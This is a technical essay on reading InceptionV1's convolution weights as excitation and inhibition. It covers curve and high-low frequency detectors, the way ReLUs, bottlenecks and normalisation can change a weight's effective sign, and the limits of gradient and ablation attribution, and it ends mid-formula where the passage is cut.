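# Reading convolution weights as excitation and inhibition in networks with ReLUs

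## InceptionV1, its ReLUs and the claim that weight signs mean excitation and inhibition

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, connected by weights, which are numbers set during training. Reading weights as excitation and inhibition means taking a positive weight from one neuron to another to mean that the first neuron's activity raises the second's, and a negative weight to mean that it reduces the second's. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by studying its parts. One of its main test cases is InceptionV1, an image classifier that a team at OpenAI analyzed neuron by neuron. The team described the work in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that began in the online journal *Distill* in March 2020.

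A weight has the same sign for every picture, but the effect one neuron has on another depends on the picture and on what the rest of the network is computing. The effect can therefore differ from what the weight's sign suggests, and how often it does depends on some details of InceptionV1's construction.

### The network

Google researchers introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, in 2014. It assigns a 224-by-224-pixel photograph to one of the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About a hundred of those categories are dog breeds, which is why so many of the network's neurons respond to snouts, fur and floppy ears.

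Most of the network consists of convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer has many channels, and each channel applies its own small set of weights at every position of the image. "Neuron" here means one channel, applied at every position, and InceptionV1 has around 10,000 of them. The usual notation gives a neuron's layer and number, so mixed3b:379 is neuron 379 of the layer mixed3b.

The layers are conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, followed by nine "mixed" layers (mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b). The first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, have 1,056 neurons and are called early vision. Starting from raw pixels, they detect edges, curves and the boundaries of objects. Later layers have neurons that respond to wheels, windows and dog heads.

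A mixed layer splits into parallel branches and stacks their outputs. The two branches that matter most for reading weights each begin with a 1x1 convolution, which combines the channels at a single position, followed by a 3x3 or 5x5 convolution, which also takes in the surrounding positions. The 1x1 step, called the bottleneck, sharply reduces the number of channels because a 5x5 convolution over all of them would take a lot of computation.

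Within any of these convolutions, a neuron at position $(x, y)$ computes a weighted sum and then cuts off the negative part:

$$z(x,y) = b + \sum_{c}\ \sum_{i,j} w_c(i,j)\; a_c(x+i,\,y+j), \qquad a(x,y) = \max(0,\, z(x,y))$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation of input neuron $c$, $w_c(i,j)$ is the weight on that neuron at the relative position $(i,j)$, and $b$ is a constant, the bias. The sum $z$ is the pre-activation. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The ReLU is "open" at a position if the pre-activation there is above zero, and a neuron "fires" on an image if its ReLU is open at any position.

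The weights between one input neuron and one output neuron form a small grid, with one weight per relative position. For a 5x5 convolution, the grid has 25 weights. Researchers read a connection by looking at this grid, which is called the weight map.

The early layers are connected by more than weights. MIT CSAIL's layer file for a copy of GoogLeNet lists max pooling and local response normalisation after the first convolution and its ReLU. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3x3 window. Local response normalisation then divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of nearby channels, so a strongly active neuron can reduce activations in those channels without any negative weight. Gorton (2024) reports in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that a popular port of the network to another software library got the normalisation slightly wrong, which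 changed the model's behaviour significantly.

### The claim and its caveat

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the founding statement of this claim in *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the Circuits thread. They wrote that when an earlier neuron fires in a given position, it excites the later neuron if the weight for that position is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Their lead example was a family of neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves. Each has positive weights from earlier curve neurons of similar orientation and negative weights from those of opposing orientation.

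ReLUs give a good reason to expect this to work. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so in every layer after conv2d0 (whose inputs are pixels) the input activations $a_c$ are zero or positive. The product of weight and activation therefore has the sign of the weight, or is zero. The later neuron's output also never falls as its pre-activation rises. So on any image, if the other inputs stay the same, activity arriving through a single negative weight can only lower the later neuron's output or leave it unchanged. This guarantee covers only one weight at one position, while a typical weight map has both signs in it, and it gives the direction of the effect but not the size.

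Even the narrow guarantee fails for many of the weight maps in the Circuits articles, because most of the neurons discussed are in branches with a bottleneck. No single stored weight connects a curve neuron in mixed3b to a neuron in mixed3a, since the signal passes through a 1x1 convolution, a ReLU and then a 5x5 convolution. The maps show the product of the two sets of weights. Olah and colleagues write that this view is often useful but "technically does ignore one ReLU non-linearity".

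A small made-up case shows what the missing ReLU can do. Suppose the earlier neuron connects to two bottleneck neurons, P and Q, with a weight of 1 each. P connects to the later neuron with a weight of 2 and Q with a weight of −3. Multiplying along each path and adding gives

$$1 \times 2 + 1 \times (-3) = -1,$$

so the displayed weight is negative and a reader would call the connection inhibitory. Now take an image on which other inputs hold Q's pre-activation far below zero. Q outputs nothing, the path through it is dead, and the only live path has a weight of 2. On this image the earlier neuron excites the later one, as long as P and the later neuron are themselves above zero. The sign on display was wrong.

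Something close to this happens in InceptionV1. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) call such products "expanded weights" and usually compute them by taking gradients through the model while ignoring its non-linear steps or replacing them with linear ones. They do this because bottleneck neurons tend to be hard to interpret, so it helps to skip over them. But they also describe a case where the method misleads. The neuron mixed3b:345 responds to boundaries between objects, whichever side has the finer texture. It combines neurons that each respond to one of the two arrangements. Fine texture on a given side excites some of these intermediate neurons and inhibits others, and the two influences cancel in the expanded weights. As a result, conv2d2:89, a fine-texture neuron two layers back, appears to hardly matter to mixed3b:345, even though it can excite or inhibit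 that neuron depending on the context.

*Zoom In* credits Gabriel Goh with discovering the first circuit motif, a pattern of connections that recurs across a network. The motif was the use of negative weights for specialization, where a neuron becomes more selective because inputs for similar but wrong patterns reduce its activation. If negative weights had little effect on real images, explanations of this kind would be in doubt.

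### Why the claim was attractive

The appeal of reading weights as excitation and inhibition is clearest from a comparison with neuroscience, where one large project is to map connectomes, the wiring diagrams of brains. As Voss and colleagues point out, a connectome shows which neurons connect, which is like knowing only which weights are not zero. It is much harder to find out whether a connection in a brain excites or inhibits, and how strongly, whereas anyone can read both from an artificial network's weight file.

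Biologists can now infer the sign of many connections in the fruit fly brain from the transmitter chemical that each synapse releases. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024) describes a network trained to identify, from electron microscope images, which of six transmitters a synapse releases. The network was right for 87% of synapses and 94% of neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a signed weight matrix built on such predictions. Each entry is the number of synapses between two neurons multiplied by the inferred sign, with connections of fewer than five synapses set to zero.

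The borrowed vocabulary fits InceptionV1 badly in one respect. In that fly matrix, a neuron's transmitter determines the sign of its connections, so all its outgoing connections have the same sign. An InceptionV1 neuron can have a positive weight to one target and a negative weight to another, and even a single weight map can contain both signs at different positions. "Excitatory" and "inhibitory" therefore describe individual weights in this setting. The actual effect of one neuron on another has to be checked separately. It is the later neuron's output on a given image minus what that output would be with the earlier neuron removed.

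The weights were appealing both because they were accessible and because they seemed to make sense. Olah and colleagues had expected a mess but found orderly, often symmetrical structure, and they concluded that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." They also stressed that such readings can be refuted, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. A weight is the same for every input, so reading it once could in principle replace inspecting a million images. Researchers still hope to read weights this way. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the observation that weights are a network's most natural global components, then turns to the obstacles to reading them directly.

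### What the neurons stand for

A weight map may show that neuron 12 inhibits neuron 40, but we learn very little from this until someone works out what each neuron responds to.

The main tool for this is feature visualization. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from an image of random noise, calculate how to change each pixel to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly, adjust the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat. Without constraints, this produces images full of high-frequency noise that excite the neuron but look unnatural, so they add constraints that favour more natural images. The result is a synthetic picture of what excites the neuron. Weight diagrams use these pictures as labels for neurons, much like variable names in a program. One picture may show only one of several things that a neuron responds to, so researchers also collect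 real photographs that activate it.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is mixed4e:55, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property and found none, since the visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. They noted that polysemantic neurons make weights harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

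The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. In superposition, each feature corresponds to a direction, or particular combination of neurons, and different features share neurons. InceptionV1 seems to contain a clear example. Layer mixed4c has a neuron for cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This does little harm because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

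In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a model to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. The ReLU can filter out small amounts of this interference.

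A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates each vector of activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are fixed directions, usually more of them than there are neurons, and the $f_i(x)$ give the strength of each direction on the current input. A penalty during training keeps most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero. The hope is that each direction, or dictionary feature, then has a single meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is one of the works that established the method on text models, and Gorton brought it back to InceptionV1, where it split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

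### Three doubts

The ReLUs are one reason to doubt that a weight's sign shows its effect. If a later neuron's pre-activation stays below zero even with the input from a modest positive weight, the neuron still outputs zero, so an excitatory weight can have no effect on most images. Where the displayed weight skips over a bottleneck, the ReLU inside the bottleneck can change the sign of the effect as well as its size.

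A negative weight lowers a neuron's output only when the image activates the inhibiting neuron and would otherwise activate the target neuron, because a ReLU's output cannot fall below zero. Olah and colleagues describe two pathways in InceptionV1, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right, that inhibit each other. On a photograph with no dog, both may well be inactive already, and then the inhibition changes nothing. Images that meet both conditions may be common, rare or absent among ordinary photographs, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

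The sign of a weight is also hard to interpret when a neuron has mixed meanings. For example, mixed4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so a large negative weight from it to a neuron in the next layer could mean that cats are evidence against whatever that neuron detects, or that cars are. We can't tell which from the weight alone. Sparse autoencoders offer better labels, but they may not remove the problem. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when the features of two layers are in superposition, the weights between those features must be too. Some of the resulting connections are interference weights, which have real effects in the network but do not improve its answers and may make them worse.

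## Reading the signs in a weight map: curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

A curve detector in mixed3b has 256 possible inputs, one for each neuron in mixed3a. Each input has a weight map of 25 numbers, so a complete description of the detector would include 6,400 signed weights. That is too many to read one by one, so the Circuits team used a procedure that reduces them to a few maps. Their claims about excitation and inhibition in InceptionV1 depend mostly on this procedure.

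### How to read a connection

*Visualizing Weights* treats the weights between two layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input neuron and output neuron. The reader starts by choosing one output neuron, which leaves a stack of grids, one per input neuron.

The reader then ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and keeps the top few. A common measure of size is the L2 norm of the grid,

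$$\|w_c\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w_c(i,j)^2}.$$

Squaring removes the signs, so a strongly inhibitory input ranks as high as a strongly excitatory one. The measure also does not depend on how often the input neuron fires.

Next come labels for the neurons at both ends, usually feature visualizations backed up by photographs.

The signs become meaningful only at this point. For example, if the upper-left cell is positive, activity in the input neuron above and to the left of the output neuron's position raises the output neuron's pre-activation.

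The last step is to compare the map with those of sibling neurons. Many neurons in early vision belong to families that detect the same pattern at different orientations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe what the weights should then look like. If $T$ replaces each neuron with its rotated sibling, the weights should approximately satisfy

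$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

with the grid itself rotating too. Nothing in InceptionV1's architecture forces rotated siblings to have rotated weights, which makes the comparison a useful check. It is easy to invent a story about one grid of 25 numbers, and much harder to explain away the same pattern turning up in each sibling at the appropriate angle. The siblings aren't fully independent evidence, though, since they come from the same training run on the same photographs.

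### Curve detectors

Mixed3b has ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Their main inputs are line detectors and earlier, less selective curve detectors in mixed3a.

*Zoom In* shows that when an early and a late curve detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in the 5x5 grid between them form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The late detector therefore gets the most excitation when the early one fires at many points along a single arc. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the early detector matches the curve better.

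For an early detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so an arc that bulges left counts as evidence against an arc that bulges right. Olah and colleagues lay out the weights among four orientations 90 degrees apart in a grid, where the arc rotates with the detector.

The negative weights may suppress responses to curves facing the wrong way. The early detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but the late ones in mixed3b do not. A reversed curve would therefore slightly activate the matching early detector and send some excitation forward, which negative weights from the opposing early detector could cancel. The weight maps fit this account, but they can't show how much of the unwanted response the negative weights remove.

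One of these neurons, mixed3b:379, has a mean pre-activation of about −200 across ImageNet and fires on just 11% of image patches. The share of whole images in which it fires somewhere must be at least as high.

Pre-activations on ordinary photographs suggest that the negative weights do inhibit mixed3b:379. Patches with straight lines or no arcs tend to leave the neuron near zero, while the patches with the most negative pre-activations contain curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. If these curves merely failed to excite the neuron, we would not expect them to lower its pre-activation more than a patch with no curve does.

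But most of that effect occurs while the pre-activation is below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero regardless. Suppose an opposing early detector contributes −50 to a pre-activation of −200. Without it the pre-activation would be −150 and the output would still be zero, so the detector doesn't change the output. Adding an excitatory input of +50 wouldn't change it either. The neuron is off in 89% of cases, so the signs of the weights can correctly show how inputs affect the pre-activation and still be a poor guide to what later layers receive.

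### High-low frequency detectors

In the curve circuit, a weight's sign depends mostly on the input neuron, but in the next example it depends just as much on the weight's position in the grid.

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine, busy texture on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines their weights, starting with mixed3a:110. Most of this neuron's strong inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups, neurons that respond to high-frequency textures and neurons that respond to low-frequency ones. One group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other detectors in the family have the same two groups of inputs, in different spatial arrangements.

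The team checked the grouping with non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring parts. For detector $n$ and input $c$, the approximation has the form

$$w_{n,c}(i,j) \approx h_c\,H_n(i,j) + l_c\,L_n(i,j), \qquad h_c,\ l_c \ge 0.$$

Here $h_c$ and $l_c$ measure how strongly input $c$ belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. The maps $H_n$ and $L_n$ describe where each group excites or inhibits the detector, and may contain both signs. The two maps turned out to be nearly mirror images in sign, so that $L_n \approx -H_n$. Substituting this in gives

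$$w_{n,c}(i,j) \approx (h_c - l_c)\,H_n(i,j).$$

The sign of a weight therefore depends on which group the input neuron mostly belongs to and which side of the detector the position is on. Whether a high-frequency neuron excites mixed3a:110 depends on the position. If the positive and negative halves of the map balance, the input neurons contribute overall only when their activity differs between the two sides. A uniform texture covering the whole window then contributes nothing overall, however strongly the input neurons fire.

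According to the article, the architecture may partly explain why the two factors are so clear. The connection from conv2d2 to these detectors passes through a bottleneck, whose few channels have much the same effect as the factorization. However, the team found similar factors in other networks, including ones without the bottleneck, so the pattern is unlikely to be only an artefact.

The weight maps also indicate that a high-low frequency detector gets its sensitivity to direction from the spatial arrangement of non-directional inputs, rather than from earlier neurons that already respond to texture contrast. The detector's behaviour had left this question open because both designs could respond similarly to test images.

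The input neuron conv2d2:181 appears to be a texture contrast detector with a direction of its own, but its weights to mixed3a:70 don't fit that label. If mixed3a:70 used that direction, the weight map should have a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead it looks like the map of an ordinary high-frequency input, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. "High-Low Frequency Detectors" suggests that conv2d2:181 may respond more strongly to high-frequency patterns. That is reasonable, but it means revising a label to fit a weight, and a reader who does this freely can make almost any map look sensible, so the revised label needs to be tested separately on images.

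The dog-head circuit has had much less scrutiny. Olah and colleagues trace the mutual inhibition of its left-facing and right-facing pathways over three layers. They planned a later article that would test this inhibition by editing the weights, but it is not among the nine articles Distill lists in the Circuits thread. In his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah does report that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals facing right. This is evidence that the network uses this neuron, but not that the two pathways inhibit each other.

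### What the seven arguments for curve detectors establish

*Zoom In* offers seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves. Four concern behaviour:

- Images optimized to make the neurons fire contain curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that activate them most contain curves at the expected orientation.
- The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds.
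- When someone rotates a photograph that activates one detector, that detector gradually stops firing and the next one in the family takes over.

The other three concern weights. The incoming weights amount to a sensible method for detecting curves. The later neurons that use the detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared a circuit with hand-set weights to the original on synthetic curves and found that the two respond in approximately the same way.

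The behavioural arguments are good evidence about what makes the neurons fire but weak evidence about inhibition. When a rotated curve stops activating a detector, the opposing early detectors may have suppressed it, or the matching ones may just have stopped exciting it. The output is zero either way, so one has to look at the weights, or at least the pre-activation, to tell these apart.

In principle, the weights could also rule out a second, rare trigger for a neuron, which no collection of photographs can do because the trigger might be missing from all of them. Any such trigger would have to reach the neuron through its incoming weights, so someone who understood all of those weights could rule it out. Olah and colleagues make a modest version of this argument. They see no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but they add that they do not understand the role of many smaller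 weights, and a rare second trigger might go unnoticed among these.

The weight-based arguments also depend on the behavioural ones. The incoming weights look like a curve-detection method only after someone has labelled the inputs as early curves and lines, and those labels come from visualizations and test images. Correcting a wrong label would change the explanation but not the sign of the weight.

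### The long tail and other sources of bias

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights matter, but they suspect that polysemantic neurons could make the role of these weights important and subtle.

It is hard to guess from a diagram of a few weights how much the omitted inputs matter. Suppose a diagram shows eight of a neuron's 256 inputs, and on some image each contributes +50, for a total of 400. Each of the other 248 contributes either +2 or −2. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 30 in either direction, which hardly matters. If they are all negative, they add up to −496 and outweigh everything in the diagram. Each small weight looks negligible in both cases. The diagram also leaves out the bias, which can decide whether the neuron fires.

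One neuron in mixed3a responds to the absence of colour. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours, so the circuit can be read as computing "none of these colours is present". But inhibition alone can't make a neuron fire. The positive input must come from the bias or the remaining weights, and a diagram of only the large negative weights leaves it out.

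In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raise the same worry about the car circuit in *Zoom In*. That circuit shows connections from windows, wheels and car bodies and implicitly leaves out every other input. They tested several ways of choosing which connections to keep. For 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several image classifiers, including an Inception model, they kept only a given share of the weight maps leading to each neuron and correlated its responses to 2,000 ImageNet images with its original responses. Keeping the maps with the largest weights preserved the responses less well than choosing maps by any of three methods that used gradients computed on images.

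This is evidence against ranking weights by size, but weaker evidence than it might seem. Hamblin and colleagues pruned whole paths running back through many layers. On such a path, a large early weight has little effect if the next connection is tiny, and ranking by size alone doesn't account for that. Someone reading only the direct inputs of one neuron avoids this mistake, but a large weight from an input that rarely fires can still mislead them.

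A little evidence from language models points the other way. *Circuit Insights* (2025) examines a feature that responds to forms of the word "all". Two of the feature's strong incoming connections also appeared in a graph of the computation on one specific prompt. *Circuit Insights* cites this as support for its assumption that the strongest connections tend to hold across contexts, but says this can't be guaranteed. One feature and one prompt are limited evidence, and they have no bearing on connections that are individually weak.

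Another approach is to study networks with far fewer weights to explain. *Visualizing Weights* mentions sparse networks as a hope, but cautions that it is speculative whether conclusions from them carry over to ordinary networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It examines what each weight does without first picking a behaviour to explain, so it can also describe weights that belong to no named circuit. InceptionV1 is not sparse, and its long tail remains unexplained.

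The choice of examples introduces a bias. Olah and colleagues say they picked the four curve detectors in their diagram to make the circuit as simple as possible, with clean weights and even spacing. They also warn that a family may not be exactly equivariant, since one member may have slightly different wiring or a small exception. Readers can do some checking with the team's interactive guide to early vision, which shows the 50 strongest connections of each neuron. The clean cases also come disproportionately from early vision, the easiest part of the network to read. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision.

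The remaining problem is that researchers often name a neuron after the images that excite it most, and those images may account for very little of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of another image classifier, ResNet-50, to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 ImageNet images. The 100 images that most activated a neuron accounted for about 1.5% of its total impact on average. That is more than seven times their share of the images, but a label based on them leaves over 98% of the impact unexamined. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone who labelled it "skiing" would misread any negative weight leading out of it.

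The curve detectors hold up better than that, partly because the team looked beyond the top images. A team member sorted more than 800 patches from across the activation range of mixed3b:379 into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The team then weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, so that common weak responses counted alongside rare strong ones. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's average activation. Some of the remainder may be noise or a response to something else, but some is labelling error. The team visualized which inputs had driven the neuron on these patches and found that many contained faint curves the sorter had missed.

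## Working out what a signed weight does on a given image

Correct labels for two neurons and the correct sign for the weight between them don't determine how one affects the other on a particular photograph. Calculating the effect requires the activations as well as the weights. For neurons in adjacent layers, the calculation is short and largely supports the Circuits team's reading. An extra ReLU between the neurons complicates the calculation.

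### Adjacent layers

Take a source neuron with activation $a$ at one position, and a target neuron with a weight $w$ on it. Let $z$ be the target's pre-activation on the image. Removing the source while every other input stays fixed takes $wa$ out of the sum, so the source's actual effect is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - wa).$$

Since $a$ is never negative and a ReLU never decreases, $\Delta$ is either zero or has the same sign as the weight. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so $|\Delta|$ is at most $|w|a$.

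To get the source neuron's contribution from all positions in the window, we replace $wa$ with a sum over the weight map, $c = \sum_{i,j} w(i,j)\,a(x+i,\,y+j)$. The effect has the sign of $c$ or is zero. If the map contains both signs, $c$ can be positive on one photograph and negative on another, depending on where in the window the source is active.

Suppose a target has a bias of −1 and two inputs, A with a weight of +2 and B with a weight of −3. The table shows B's effect on three images. The last column gives B's attribution, which is B's activation times the gradient of the target's output with respect to that activation.

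| A | B | Pre-activation | Output | Output without B | Actual effect of B | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | −5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the image where B is 0.5, B lowers the output from 3 to 1.5, the full effect of its weight times its activation. When B is 1.5, it lowers the pre-activation by 4.5, but the output can fall only from 3 to 0, so a third of the inhibition has no effect. When A is inactive, the bias alone keeps the target off, so B doesn't change the output.

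Excitation can also have no effect on the output. When A is 2 and B is 1.5, A adds 4 to the pre-activation, but the output is zero with or without it.

### Why a gradient can miss inhibition

Removing sources one at a time is slow, since each removal takes another pass through the network. A gradient is much faster, because one backward pass gives the attributions of all the sources. But a gradient describes only very small changes, and on the image with A at 2 and B at 1.5, a very small change to B leaves the target off. B's attribution is therefore zero, although B is the only reason the target is off.

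For a single weight between adjacent layers, the attribution of an inhibitory source is exact while the target fires, but that of an excitatory source may be too large. With B at 0.5, for instance, A's attribution is 4, but removing A lowers the target's output by only 1.5, to zero. While the target is silent, every attribution is zero, which is exact for excitatory sources but misses any inhibition that is keeping the target off.

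Gradient times input can greatly overstate an input's contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input is just above 10, the output is barely above zero, but gradient times input assigns the input a contribution of slightly more than 10. Ranking neurons by activation alone is no better, because activations after a ReLU are never negative and so can't show which way a neuron influences the output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) makes this point and also reports influence scores with the wrong sign in a network that classifies the sentiment of text.

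One way to recover the missing inhibition is to take the gradient of the target's pre-activation instead of its output. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha et al., 2024) does this for mixed3b:379, after observing that the ReLU makes standard tools poorly suited to studying inhibition. Between adjacent layers, this gradient is just the weight, so B gets −4.5 whenever it is at 1.5, even on the image where A is silent and B doesn't change the output. The pre-activation's gradient therefore counts some inhibition that has no effect, along with the real inhibition that the output's gradient misses. The paper deals with this by looking for images with large excitation and large inhibition at once.

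Another option is to add up the gradient of the output as B rises from 0 to 1.5 with A fixed at 2. The gradient is −3 until B reaches 1 and zero after that, so the total is −3, which equals the actual effect. Integrated gradients, the usual form of this method, scales up all the inputs together. In this example the pre-activation would then stay below zero throughout, and the method would again assign B no effect.

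Removing inputs one at a time can also miss inhibition. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which one neuron in effect computes $\max(0,\,1 - i_1 - i_2)$, with both inputs at 1. Removing either input leaves the output at zero, because the other is enough to keep the neuron off. Removing both raises the output to 1. Each input therefore has an actual effect of zero, even though the two together fully inhibit the neuron. This could easily happen in InceptionV1, where a curve detector gets negative weights from several neurons that respond to similar curves.

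The DeepLIFT method handles this case by comparing each activation with a reference value, here zero, and dividing the change in output among the inputs, so each input gets −0.5. The basic version fails on A and B. The output is zero whether both are present or both are absent, so there is no change to divide.

Shrikumar and colleagues get around this by treating positive and negative contributions separately, which approximates the Shapley value. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. If B is added before A, it changes nothing, and if it is added after A, it lowers the output by 3. Its Shapley value is therefore −1.5, and A's is +1.5. B's actual effect is still −3, because that is measured by removing B from this image, whereas the Shapley value divides credit among the inputs.

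### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee about signs holds only if "removing" a neuron means setting it to zero. Many researchers prefer to set it to its average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies circuits in language models, gives the usual reason, that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no particular reason to treat it as neutral. But if a source neuron is less active than average on an image, replacing its activation with the average makes it more active. The measured effect of this replacement is either zero or has the sign of $w(a - \bar a)$, where $a$ is the source's activation on the image and $\bar a$ is its average.

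Suppose B averages 1 over the dataset. On the image with A at 2 and B at 0.5, the output is 1.5. Setting B to its average lowers the output to 0, so B appears to contribute +1.5 through a weight of −3. The calculation is right, but it shows that B inhibits the target less on this image than it would at its average value, which a reader could mistake for excitation.

The same thing can happen with any constant above zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that hurts the model's performance least, and argues that other replacements do extra damage by feeding misleading values to the rest of the network. This method is sensible for measuring how important a component is, but poor for checking a sign. Zero is also a less arbitrary replacement for a neuron like mixed3b:379, which outputs zero on most image patches, than for the parts of a language model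 that are rarely at zero.

Layers without weights can also change the effect of a signed weight. Max pooling is the milder case, because it never turns a rise in the source into a fall in the pooled value and so can't reverse the sign of a weight. But it can make a source irrelevant, because when the largest activation in a window is removed, the second largest often takes its place. Where pooling windows overlap, one source position can also reach the target through several weights with different signs. Some neurons in the mixed layers have a branch with max pooling followed by a 1x1 convolution. Diagrams of these neurons repeat a single weight over the whole pooling window, which looks like a sum over positions, although only the largest activation counts.

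Local response normalisation, which shrinks activations where nearby channels are active, can reverse the sign. PyTorch's *LocalResponseNorm* documentation gives the general formula, and a contributor to a software port of InceptionV1, liv0617 (2024), in *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1*, read the constants from the original model file. With those constants, channel $c$ becomes

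$$\tilde a_c = \frac{a_c}{\sqrt{2 + 10^{-4}\sum_{c'=c-5}^{c+5} a_{c'}^2}}.$$

One of the two normalisation layers takes its input from conv2d2, so it lies on every connection from conv2d2 to mixed3a, including those that build the high-low frequency detectors.

A channel with a positive weight can lower its target's pre-activation by increasing the divisor applied to a neighbouring channel. For example, if two neighbouring channels both have an activation of 200 and the other nearby channels are silent, the divisor is $\sqrt{10}$ and each channel comes out at about 63.2. If the first has a weight of +0.2 to some target and the second has a weight of +1, together they contribute 75.9. Removing the first channel reduces the divisor to $\sqrt{6}$, which raises the second channel's output, and therefore the total, to 81.6.

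This reversal requires strong activity. If the activations in the neighbourhood are around 10, the divisor stays close to $\sqrt{2}$ and the reversal disappears unless the weights are very unequal. Normalisation still matters for the network as a whole, and its constants don't appear in any weight map. With the incorrect constants from the port error that Gorton reported, liv0617's plots of the curve detectors' responses to synthetic curves looked very different from the published ones. The corrected constants reproduced the originals.

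### One ReLU between source and target

Most of the maps in the Circuits articles skip over at least one intermediate layer. Suppose the source has a weight $u_k$ to intermediate neuron $k$, which has a weight $v_k$ to the target. A silent intermediate neuron passes on no small changes, so on a given image the effective weight from source to target is

$$w_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{k\,:\,z_k > 0} u_k v_k,$$

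where $z_k$ is the pre-activation of intermediate neuron $k$. This is the gradient of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source. The expanded weight in the diagrams is the same sum over all the intermediate neurons, whether they fire or not. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concedes in an aside that removing the non-linearities is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior". It defends the practice as a guide to what the source would do if the intermediate neurons fired.

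In a convolutional network, each cell of the map has its own version of this sum. A bottleneck neuron may fire at the upper left of the window and be silent at the lower right, so the two cells can have different live paths on the same photograph. The effective map can change from one image position to the next even though the displayed map is fixed.

The weights alone limit the effective weight, which can't exceed the sum of the positive products $u_k v_k$ or fall below the sum of the negative ones. If all the products have the same sign, the guarantee from adjacent layers still holds despite the extra ReLU, because every path either contributes with that sign or contributes nothing. It would be easy and useful to print these two sums next to each expanded weight, because a value of −1 made up of 0 and −1 deserves much more trust than one made up of +20 and −21.

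The worst case is a sum of exactly zero. Consider

$$t = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(r - s),$$

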